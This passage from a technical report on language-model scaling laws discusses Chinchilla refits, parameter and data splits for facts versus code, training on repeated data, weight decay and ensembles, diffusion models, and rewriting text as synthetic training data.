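The refit is not precise enough to show that the two terms are exactly equal. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the losses from the chart only to within about 0.01, and their estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03. Both errors are larger than the difference between Chinchilla's two terms.

The refit also raised E by more than 0.12 nats, which is more than all the remaining loss due to finite text under the refit. Some of the loss that more text could remove under the first fit therefore counts as unpredictable under the second. Curve fitting can't easily separate tokens that nobody could predict from tokens that a model could predict only after training on an impossibly large amount of text. If a lot of rare knowledge takes that much text to learn, E may include some of the loss from not knowing it.

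Adding the terms together assumes that an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a tiny model as in a huge one. *Skaling* (2026) replaces the formula with one in which the effects of size and text depend on each other. The new formula predicted losses better than Chinchilla's on a large published set of training runs. Its advantage was greatest when both formulas were fitted to a sparse selection of runs and used to predict much larger ones, where its error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's. If size and text do interact, there is no unique way to divide the remaining loss between them.

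The advice to increase both inputs together doesn't depend on the choice of formula, since DeepMind's first two methods reached it without one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports it. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text, according to Bi and others (2024), whom Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

### Over 99% of the text for half a nat

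We can use the same formula to compare the two ways of measuring effort from the beginning of this report. Suppose one model with 70 billion parameters is trained on 5 billion tokens, and another of the same size is trained on Chinchilla's full 1.4 trillion. The extra text makes up 99.6% of the second model's training text and, because the models are the same size, 99.6% of its compute.

With the published constants, the text term falls from 0.79 to 0.16, so this extra text removes about 0.63 nats. With the refit, it removes about 0.52. A model that assigns equal probability to each of Chinchilla's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. The first 5 billion tokens would therefore reduce the loss by almost 8 nats, and the remaining 99.6% of the text would contribute only 6% or 7% of the total improvement.

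The later improvement is still substantial when measured in perplexity, which falls from about 13 to 7 by the published constants. The second model is in effect choosing among about half as many tokens.

The 5-billion-token figure is an extrapolation and probably optimistic. At that point, the model would have seen 0.07 tokens per parameter. The five outliers in the DeepMind data were the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. A real 70-billion-parameter model might therefore have learned less from its first 5 billion tokens than the formula predicts, and more from the rest. Even so, someone looking only at the loss would not guess how small a fraction of the training those first tokens were.

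### What a hundredth of a nat can hold

The late improvement looks small because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular fact. Suppose a fact comes up once per billion tokens, and learning it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.5. Each time the fact comes up, the loss on that token falls by

ln(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 6.2 nats

which is an enormous improvement. Spread over a billion tokens, it lowers the average loss by only 6.2 billionths of a nat.

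According to the refit, doubling Chinchilla's text would lower its loss by 0.017 nats. If all of that came from such facts, the model would have learned

0.017 / 0.0000000062 ≈ 2.7 million facts

If each fact came up only once per 100 billion tokens, the number would be 270 million. These are upper limits, because some of the improvement would come from style, rare constructions and better reasoning. Even so, two models whose losses differ only in the second decimal place could differ by millions of facts.

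Tests of obscure knowledge find large differences that would not show up in the average loss. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from those with millions of publications to those with fewer than 50. Software looked up each reference and scored it from 0 to 1 by how well its title, authors, year and other details matched a real publication.

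The main analysis covered 16 standard models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. In three of the four model families, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 0.22 to 0.24 higher. Ten times as many publications on a topic raised the score by about 0.08. In those three families, a tenfold increase in model size therefore raised scores about as much as a thousandfold increase in publications.

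This comparison may overstate the importance of parameters. The number of publications is a poor proxy for how often a model saw each one, because a larger literature contains more papers as well as more citations of the famous ones. The experiment also doesn't hold the training text fixed, so it can't show how a developer should divide a given amount of compute.

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold. A network with more facts than dimensions has to store them in overlapping form, so each fact interferes slightly with the others. The model recalls a fact only if it has seen it often enough for the signal to stand out from this interference. More parameters reduce the interference, which brings rarer facts above the threshold. The theory fits the scores, but the researchers don't claim to have observed the mechanism. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that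 the earlier trivia test by Kandpal and others showed a similar steady rise with the logarithm of model size.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues instead that knowledge does not improve with scale in the way that procedural abilities do. The results for the 16 models count against a general ceiling, but they also suggest why a study might find one. Below a certain size, which differs between families, a model makes up plausible references and gets almost nothing right. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored only 0.054. A study that compared only models below that size would find that making them larger barely helped.

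### Facts and code have different optima

If individual abilities contribute so little to the average loss, the best split for the average may not be best for any of them. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) by repeating DeepMind's second method with separate measurements for factual questions and code.

They used nine compute budgets, again from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. About 58% of the training documents were rich in facts, 20% contained code, and the rest fell into neither group. They tested the models on 19 sets of questions, including trivia and exam questions for knowledge and programming problems for code. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers instead of its accuracy, because small models get too few answers right for accuracy to be informative.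 They formed their hypotheses on one half of the tests and checked them on the other half.

For a given amount of compute, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the one Meta's scaling law predicted would be best for average loss. The best model for code was smaller and trained on more text. The pattern appeared in both halves of the tests, and for factual questions the difference was clearest at the lower compute budgets.

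One possible explanation is that the training mix contained almost three times as much factual text as code. A model trained on little code will benefit from training on more text, because that is the only way it gets more code. To test this, the researchers varied the mix at the smallest budget, from 22% to 85% factual text and from 11% to over 80% code, and trained 16 models on each mix.

The mix explained part of the difference. As the share of code rose, the best model for code became larger, because it needed more capacity to learn from the extra code. The same happened with facts. But when Roberts and colleagues compared mixes with equal shares of each, such as 40% facts in one and 40% code in the other, factual questions still required more parameters. The best size also grew faster with the share of facts than with the share of code. The best sizes for code and facts were the same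 only when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which fits the earlier experiments on storage. Tests with many programming languages also seemed to require more parameters than tests with only Python. Knowing the syntax of a rarely used language may be more like knowing a fact than having a skill. However, the researchers did not design the tests to compare languages, and they treat this as a hypothesis.

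The result affects how developers choose a model's size, because they usually pick the size that minimises the loss on a sample of general text. In these experiments, the loss on web text followed the results for factual questions, and the loss on a code collection followed the results for code. With the original mix, the choice of sample changed the best number of parameters by over 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. With some other mixes, the difference was almost 50%.

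These adjustments are small compared with the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had four times as many parameters for the same compute, which was so far past the best split that even its factual knowledge was worse. Chinchilla's better recall is therefore consistent with the finding that facts need relatively more parameters.

Roberts and colleagues' largest compute budget was only about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's. They point out that the loss curves become flatter at larger budgets, so a developer may lose little by choosing a somewhat wrong model size. They tested different data mixes only at the smallest budget, and used code to represent reasoning in general.

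### Mathematics, chess and sparse models

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with different methods. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, they trained families of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, on the same 125 billion tokens.

Adding experts, which increases the total number of parameters, always lowered the training loss, and accuracy rose on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, but then fell in some of the models even though their training loss was still improving. It peaked at around 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. This ratio matches Chinchilla's, but that may be a coincidence, since most of these parameters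 are unused for any given token.

Among models with the same training loss, those that used more parameters per token were better at mathematics. Reasoning therefore seems to require enough text for the model's size and enough computation on each token. Models with too many experts remained at a disadvantage even after further training with rewards for correct answers, and even when they were allowed to compute for longer when answering. However, adding mostly idle parameters kept improving performance on facts.

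*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a partly similar result by comparing existing models from many families. Its best allocation for MATH, a set of competition problems, has relatively more tokens, while its best allocations for HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard have relatively more parameters. The paper presents these results as agreeing with Roberts and colleagues. The MATH result does, but BIG-Bench Hard contains many problems that require several steps of reasoning. If the best allocation for it also has relatively more parameters, a simple division between knowledge and reasoning doesn't explain the results.

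Chess is an extreme case, because a model can learn a great deal about it from a few fixed rules. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models trained on chess and found that the best ones were smaller, and trained on more tokens, than the usual rule for language recommends. The exponent for text, β, was about 0.68, so halving the text term takes 2.8 times as many tokens in chess, compared with 6.7 times in the refitted formula for language. Each additional token seems to help more in chess, although the starting point matters too. The gap between the best splits for chess and language narrowed as compute increased, so the preference for small models may not hold for large runs.

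### Which input limits which kind of learning

While fresh text lasts, compute limits how low the average loss can go. A developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens, and near the best split, extra compute helps about equally in either place. If a model has too few parameters or too few tokens, the developer has usually divided the compute badly or, as with Llama-3, chosen a smaller model to save money when running it.

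Adding parameters is usually the more useful way to increase a model's factual knowledge, as long as the model has seen each fact a reasonable number of times. Mixture-of-experts models can add parameters with little extra computation per token, so factual knowledge is limited more by storage than by computation. The evidence for this is stronger for recalling individual facts than for combining them.

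For code and mathematics, more text is usually the better choice, provided that the model also does enough computation on each token. I expect this to apply to other skills built from reusable procedures, but the BIG-Bench Hard result is a reason not to assume that it applies to all reasoning. Neither compute nor data limits the learning of common grammar much at this scale, because even short training runs provide enough of both.

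However, some kinds of text were scarcer than others. When DeepMind trained Chinchilla, released in 2022, it was already repeating Wikipedia even though it had more than a trillion unused tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues report that training covered only 13% of the available code and 21% of the news, but went through the main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

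## What more compute buys when text must be repeated

A developer who has run out of fresh text can still use more compute by training on the same text again, as DeepMind did with Wikipedia. The first few repeats of a corpus lower the loss almost as much as new text would. After that the gains shrink, and with standard settings the loss eventually rises. Researchers have found ways to get much more out of a fixed corpus, but they have tested these methods on small models and mostly measured average loss. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from better knowledge of the world.

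### Why a second pass teaches less

When a model trains on a passage for the second time, its earlier updates have made that passage more probable, so there is less error left to correct. The model can also lower its training loss by memorising the passage's exact wording, including typos, which doesn't help it predict other text. If this makes its predictions for new text worse, the model is overfitting. Researchers who study repetition therefore measure the loss on text they have kept out of training.

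Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before. The total value of U unique tokens is then

U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …

This is a geometric series, and its sum is approximately

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′, the effective amount of data, is the amount of fresh text that would lower the loss as much as training on the repeated text does. It replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula. R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the fraction of its value that the text loses with each pass. Fitting R* to 182 training runs gave 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

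For 1 trillion unique tokens, 4 passes and 40 passes give

1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 3.73 trillion

1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−39/15.39)) ≈ 15.2 trillion

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.73 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion | 39% |
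| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16.4 trillion | 0% |

The figure for 4 passes is well supported. In the largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion tokens without repeats. For a smaller model, average scores on 19 language tasks did not fall noticeably until after about 4 passes.

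The figure for 40 passes is much less certain. In runs with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training. The formula can't describe a rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit. The constant also depends on which runs are used in the fit. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula and got 7.8 from their own runs and 23.8 from a broader selection of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. With these values, 4 passes over a trillion tokens are worth 3.5 to 3.8 trillion, but 40 passes could be worth 8.7 to 20 trillion.

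These results apply to repeating a whole corpus. Hernandez and others (2022), whom Muennighoff and colleagues cite, repeated just 0.1% of the training data 100 times, and the model became significantly worse. A developer who tries to teach a model an encyclopedia by repeating the text 100 times during a large training run therefore risks making the model worse.

Code can make up for some of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English text with Python code without lowering its average score on the language tasks. Its score on bAbI, a set of reasoning questions about very short stories, jumped as soon as they added code. They suggest that code teaches a model to track a changing state over long stretches of text.

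### Weight decay and ensembles

Compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* and ask how low the loss can go if text is limited but compute is not. They trained their models on just 200 million tokens of web text.

The first experiments used the standard approach of training larger models for more passes over the same text. Both changes eventually caused overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75 nats per token.

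The remedy was a much stronger version of a common technique called weight decay. At every update, weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Developers often set its strength to 0.1, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2. With the right setting for each size, larger models were always better. The loss followed the formula

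loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. By this formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of that limit, so making a single model larger soon stops being useful.

Kim and colleagues got below the limit with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation, which they take from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that a single model tends to learn one of several useful clues in the text, while independently trained models learn different ones. Large ensembles also worked best when each member was trained with more passes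 and less weight decay than was best for a single model, so some overfitting by each member seems to help the ensemble.

| Training on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, best model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 (estimate) |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 (estimate) |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 (estimate) |

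The standard approach would need about 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure is extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text. Nearly half of the improvement in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 comes from ensembles, and the rest comes from weight decay and larger models.

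Training the five models took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each made 16 passes over the data, as the researchers' usual settings for ensembles imply. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens.

Running the result doesn't have to take much compute, though. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size but kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the new model's size. Even when a single model generated the text, a new model of the same size outperformed that model.

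The improvements carried over to three multiple-choice tests: PIQA, which asks about everyday physical actions, and SciQ and ARC Easy, which ask about school science. The best ensemble scored over 9% higher on average than the best model with standard settings. The best distilled model, which had 300 million parameters, scored about 7% higher than a model of the same size with standard settings. The researchers chose their methods before looking at these tests, so they did not tune the methods to the tests.

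They also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the usual settings averaged 39.2%. The gain came from smaller batches, repetition and ensembles; stronger weight decay did not help. Llama had already learned a lot from its original training, so the result doesn't show that 4 billion tokens would be enough to learn mathematics from scratch.

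### Two new scaling laws

The formula for effective data treats repeats as worth less and less, but never as harmful. Lovelace and colleagues instead count every repeated token as fully fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

N is again the number of parameters, and P is a constant that measures how badly a training method overfits. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. In a more detailed version, it grows faster than the number of repeats, roughly as R^1.7.

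They fitted the constants to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the detailed version gives these values:

| Passes | Loss removed by the extra training | Loss added by overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

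The model is therefore about 0.2 nats worse after 16 passes than after 8. Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results. Stronger decay made models slightly worse after a single pass, so it helps only when text is scarce enough.

Lovelace and colleagues' formula also leads them to recommend larger models and fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues did. They tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using the size and number of passes given by the older formula, a model with 950 million parameters trained for 7 passes reached a perplexity of 19.3, while a model set by their own formula, with 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, reached 17.7. They trace the disagreement to the older formula's starting constants, which came from a different set of training runs. When they replaced these constants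 with ones fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the older formula also favoured larger models.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, instead drop the Chinchilla formula's assumption that extra text helps small and large models equally. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens and found that larger models gained more from extra text. Their formula, called SoftQ, combines the two effects before calculating the loss:

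L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

If the model is very small, the term with N dominates the bracket, so more text barely changes the total. The constant ρ controls how sharply the limit shifts from model size to text. The formula builds on the theory of quanta by Michaud and others. It leaves out the number of passes because Xu and colleagues had already chosen the best number of passes and weight decay for each combination of model and corpus.

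When fitted to the three smaller corpora, SoftQ predicted the losses for the 400-million-token corpus with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with about 0.03 for both the Chinchilla formula and the one from Muennighoff and colleagues. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results best.

In both new laws, the effect of limited text depends on the size of the model, and both groups found that strong weight decay is essential when text is scarce. The main difference is that Lovelace and colleagues predict what happens when a developer keeps the settings fixed and repeats the text too often, while Xu and colleagues predict the best result after careful tuning.

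Neither law can safely be extrapolated to training on trillions of tokens. SoftQ's estimate of the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite text is 0.31 nats, whereas Kim and colleagues' estimates for the same source of text are around 1.9. The formulas can agree closely within the tested range and still give different predictions far beyond it. Large corpora may also tolerate more repetition than small ones, according to theoretical work by Yan and others (2025) that *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reviews.

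### Diffusion models and hidden words

To train a masked diffusion language model, a program hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The program hides different tokens on every pass, so the model has new predictions to make even when the text repeats. A next-token model, by contrast, predicts the same words from the same preceding text on every pass.

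For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the next-token models reached their lowest loss after 50 passes and the diffusion models after 500. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models. By the formula for effective data, 100 passes over a corpus would then be equivalent to one pass over 91 times as much unique text for a diffusion model, but only 16 times as much for a next-token model.

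The diffusion models needed far more compute to benefit from this. Earlier studies that Prabhudesai and colleagues cite found that diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss on fresh text. In the new experiments, next-token models were also ahead at first, and diffusion models overtook them only after many repeats.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar crossover with larger models. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters did about as well with 500 million unique tokens as a next-token model did with 1.5 billion unique tokens. The crossover came later when the models had more unique text, and with enough text it did not happen within the 96 billion tokens of training.

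But these comparisons may have handicapped the next-token models. Xu and colleagues point out that both studies used a weight decay of 0.1. They repeated the comparison for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The bottom row shows that most of the original gap disappears once both models have strong weight decay. The small difference in that row isn't evidence that next-token models are better, because the diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly reports that next-token models can match diffusion models with enough protection against overfitting, and attributes the diffusion models' advantage mainly to the random hiding of tokens.

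Ni and colleagues had tried adding noise to the input or parameters of next-token models, which helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. This doesn't rule out overfitting as the explanation, because much stronger weight decay is a different remedy. The evidence so far favours the view that diffusion models mostly benefited from better protection against overfitting, at least for small models and when judged by loss. Xu and colleagues did not repeat Ni and colleagues' largest experiment, in which a diffusion model overtook a next-token model after about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code.

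Hiding tokens can still help a next-token model. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some earlier tokens hidden. Combined with strong weight decay, this lowered the loss of their largest model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

### What repetition can do for facts

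Repeating a corpus exposes a model to each fact more often. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a fact that appears once per trillion comes up 15 times in one pass and 60 times in four. This should help if the model has capacity left to store the fact, but it may do nothing if more common facts have already used that capacity, since Pan and colleagues' small network still gave wrong answers about rare facts after extra passes.

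A larger model could store more facts, but with standard weight decay it would also overfit sooner. When Ni and colleagues trained next-token models on 1 billion tokens for 96 passes, those with 8 billion parameters did worse than those with 1 billion. A mixture-of-experts model, which can otherwise store more facts with little extra compute, did worst. Strong weight decay could prevent this overfitting and let a developer increase both model size and the number of passes. But it could also make rare facts harder to retain, because it shrinks the parameters at every update, while the text that would reinforce a rare fact seldom appears.

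More passes over a corpus can't teach a model a fact that is missing from the text and can't be worked out from the rest. Suppose a fact appears at random, on average once per billion tokens. A corpus of 200 million tokens then has an 18% chance of containing it, and one 5.17 times as large has a 64% chance. Kim and colleagues' best method might match the average loss of a model trained on the larger corpus, but it couldn't learn facts that appear only there, so it would have to compensate by predicting other things better.

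Xu and colleagues found that hiding words improved their model most on tokens that followed confusing text, such as rare names, mixed alphabets or messy web pages. The right answer was often a common word or a punctuation mark, and most of the improvement did not come from recalling obscure facts. This concerns only one method, but it shows that reducing the number of tokens a model needs overall does not necessarily reduce the number it needs to learn facts.

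None of these studies of repeated pretraining reports factual recall separately. PIQA, SciQ and ARC Easy require some knowledge of the world, but a model can also do better on them by understanding the questions better or ruling out implausible answers. The 19 tasks that Lovelace and colleagues used seem to include trivia questions, but their main results give only an average. Xu and colleagues' largest gain was on BoolQ, where the model's score rose from 45% to 55%, but the questions are yes/no, so guessing would score 50%.

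Ni and colleagues' result on the MMLU exam questions comes closest to a test of knowledge, though MMLU also tests reasoning. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters scored about 33% after training on the same 1 billion tokens 480 times, while guessing would score 25%. Heavy repetition of a small corpus therefore probably adds a little knowledge.

Average loss can also hide improvements. Ni and colleagues found that a model's benchmark scores could keep rising after its loss on new text had started to get worse, which can happen when the model becomes overconfident in its wrong predictions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same pattern in later training on worked examples of long reasoning. Accuracy rose with more passes over the examples until the models had almost memorised them. One interpretation in the paper is that repetition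 brought out abilities the models already had instead of teaching new ones.

There are more direct tests of recall, such as *NanoKnow* (2026), which is designed to check whether models answer questions from memory more accurately when the answers appear more often in their training text. Nobody seems to have run such a test on models trained with different numbers of passes over the same corpus. Earlier work reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025) shows that repetition reliably makes models memorise passages, and that larger models need fewer repeats. But a model that can recite a passage can't necessarily answer a differently worded question about it, and another pass over the corpus only repeats the original wording.

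## Using compute to make new training data

A developer can use spare compute to produce new training data instead of repeating a corpus. A model can rewrite existing text, which gives each fact new wordings. A program can generate artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, for a model to learn from before it trains on text. Or a model can attempt tasks and learn from whether its answers were right, which is a form of reinforcement learning. These methods get their information from different sources, so they can teach a model different things.

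### Facts a model can recite but not retrieve

In a 2023 paper, before their work on storage, Allen-Zhu and Li showed why new wordings matter. They used the same kind of invented biographies, with six sentences for each of 100,000 people. They trained networks on all the biographies, then on questions about half of the people, and tested the networks by asking the same questions about the other half.

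With one biography per person, a network could predict the start of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Varying the biographies solved this problem, but larger networks and up to 1,350 passes over the biographies did not.

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
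| One per person, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five per person, reworded but in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording but in random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |

To explain this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts from a network's activations. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time from the activations just after the person's name, but nearly 100% of the time from those just before the employer appeared in the text. The network had linked the employer to the facts that came before it, as if it had learned that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and went to MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only a name doesn't supply those facts. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers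 could identify nearly all six facts from the activations right after the name.

This problem is probably milder in real corpora. When the researchers included questions about half of the people in the first stage of training, the network correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. Including several differently worded biographies of some people also made it easier to retrieve facts about people with only one. The web contains plenty of questions, and plenty of people have many pages about them. Still, the rarest facts have the fewest wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining. A small model can do this because the facts are already in the text.

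### Turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used rewriting to teach the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 the contents of a small library. The library held 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens.

The method, EntiGraph, first has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document. GPT-4 then gets the document again, with two or three items from the list, and describes how those items are related. A list of 30 items contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short article can produce a lot of varied text. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens this way, 350 times as many as in the library.

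After training on this text, Llama answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the library. Guessing would score 25%.

| What Llama had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its original training only | 39.5% |
| Training on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Original training, plus a search tool that finds relevant passages | 60.4% |
| Training on the EntiGraph text, plus the search tool | 62.6% |

Training on the library itself gave a score below 39.5%. Training on plain paraphrases also worked less well than EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens because the scores were rising too slowly. With EntiGraph, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of generated tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points but required twice as much new text as the one before.

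A model can learn more from generated text even when that text adds no facts. Yang and colleagues suggest that EntiGraph helps by rearranging knowledge. Suppose one page of a book says that Anna taught Ben, and another says that Ben married Clara. A model trained on the book may learn both facts without connecting Anna to Clara. A generated passage about the two women can state that Anna taught Clara's husband.

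They turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. The source states a fraction *p* of all possible links between items. At each step, the generator picks two items at random. If a chain of stated links connects them, it writes down the links from the first item to every other item in the chain. After *t* steps, the fraction of links that a model could have memorised is roughly

p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t)

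C is the fraction of links that the source doesn't state but that follow from links it does state. These links fall into types, where μ(k) is how common type k is and a_k is the chance that a single step writes down a given link of that type. Links that lie on many chains tend to appear early and others much later, so accuracy grows quickly at first, then slowly, and levels off at p + C. More generated text can't raise it above that level, because the remaining links don't follow from anything in the source.

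The formula closely fits the measured accuracy, but it has enough adjustable constants to fit many smooth curves. The argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on the exact fit.

Llama can't have been learning only what GPT-4 already knew, because GPT-4 scored 51.3% without access to the library, less than Llama's 56.2%. But Llama benefited from GPT-4's ability to work out connections, and the researchers did not test whether Llama could write useful text for itself. They checked some of the generated text by hand and found no false statements, though they expect more mistakes with harder material such as research papers.

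### Rewriting the web

Developers now rewrite text on a far larger scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The largest model, Trinity Large, trained on 17 trillion tokens.

Generating new training data takes little compute if the generator is small. If a generator with 1 billion parameters reads one token for each token it writes, every new token takes about 4 billion operations. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on that token requires 420 billion, about 100 times as many. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the difference in chip time is smaller, but training would still account for most of the total.

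A small model seems to be good enough for generating training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote pages from FineWeb-HQ, a selection of educational web text, in different formats. For each format, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

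| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ, not rewritten | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best web collection they tested | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages of facts | 11.81 |

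The maths problems in the table came from a generator with 1 billion parameters. Using a generator with 27 billion gave a slightly lower score, 14.76, and using one with 270 million gave only 13.80. When the researchers trained a larger model, with 6.2 billion parameters, a generator with 12 billion gave the best score, but only 0.21 points above the one with 1 billion.

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most simple restatement adds little to well-chosen web text. That is true in comparison with DCLM, but models trained on the Wikipedia-style text scored 1.3 points higher than models trained on the FineWeb-HQ pages it came from, so restatement can help even if choosing better pages helps more. The benchmarks also include maths problems and questions about tables, so some of the gains from rewriting text in those formats may come from practice with the test format. The average score doesn't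 measure how many more facts the models could recall.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models to find the best proportion of rewritten text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web pages. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages, models could reach the same loss as with web pages alone using a fifth to a tenth as many tokens, at least in long training runs. The best share was usually around 30%.

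The web pages were unfiltered, so rewriting them in clear English also removed a lot of junk, which a developer could have filtered out without generating anything. The benefit also appeared to shrink in larger models. A large developer with carefully filtered text therefore might not see such an enormous reduction in the data it needs.

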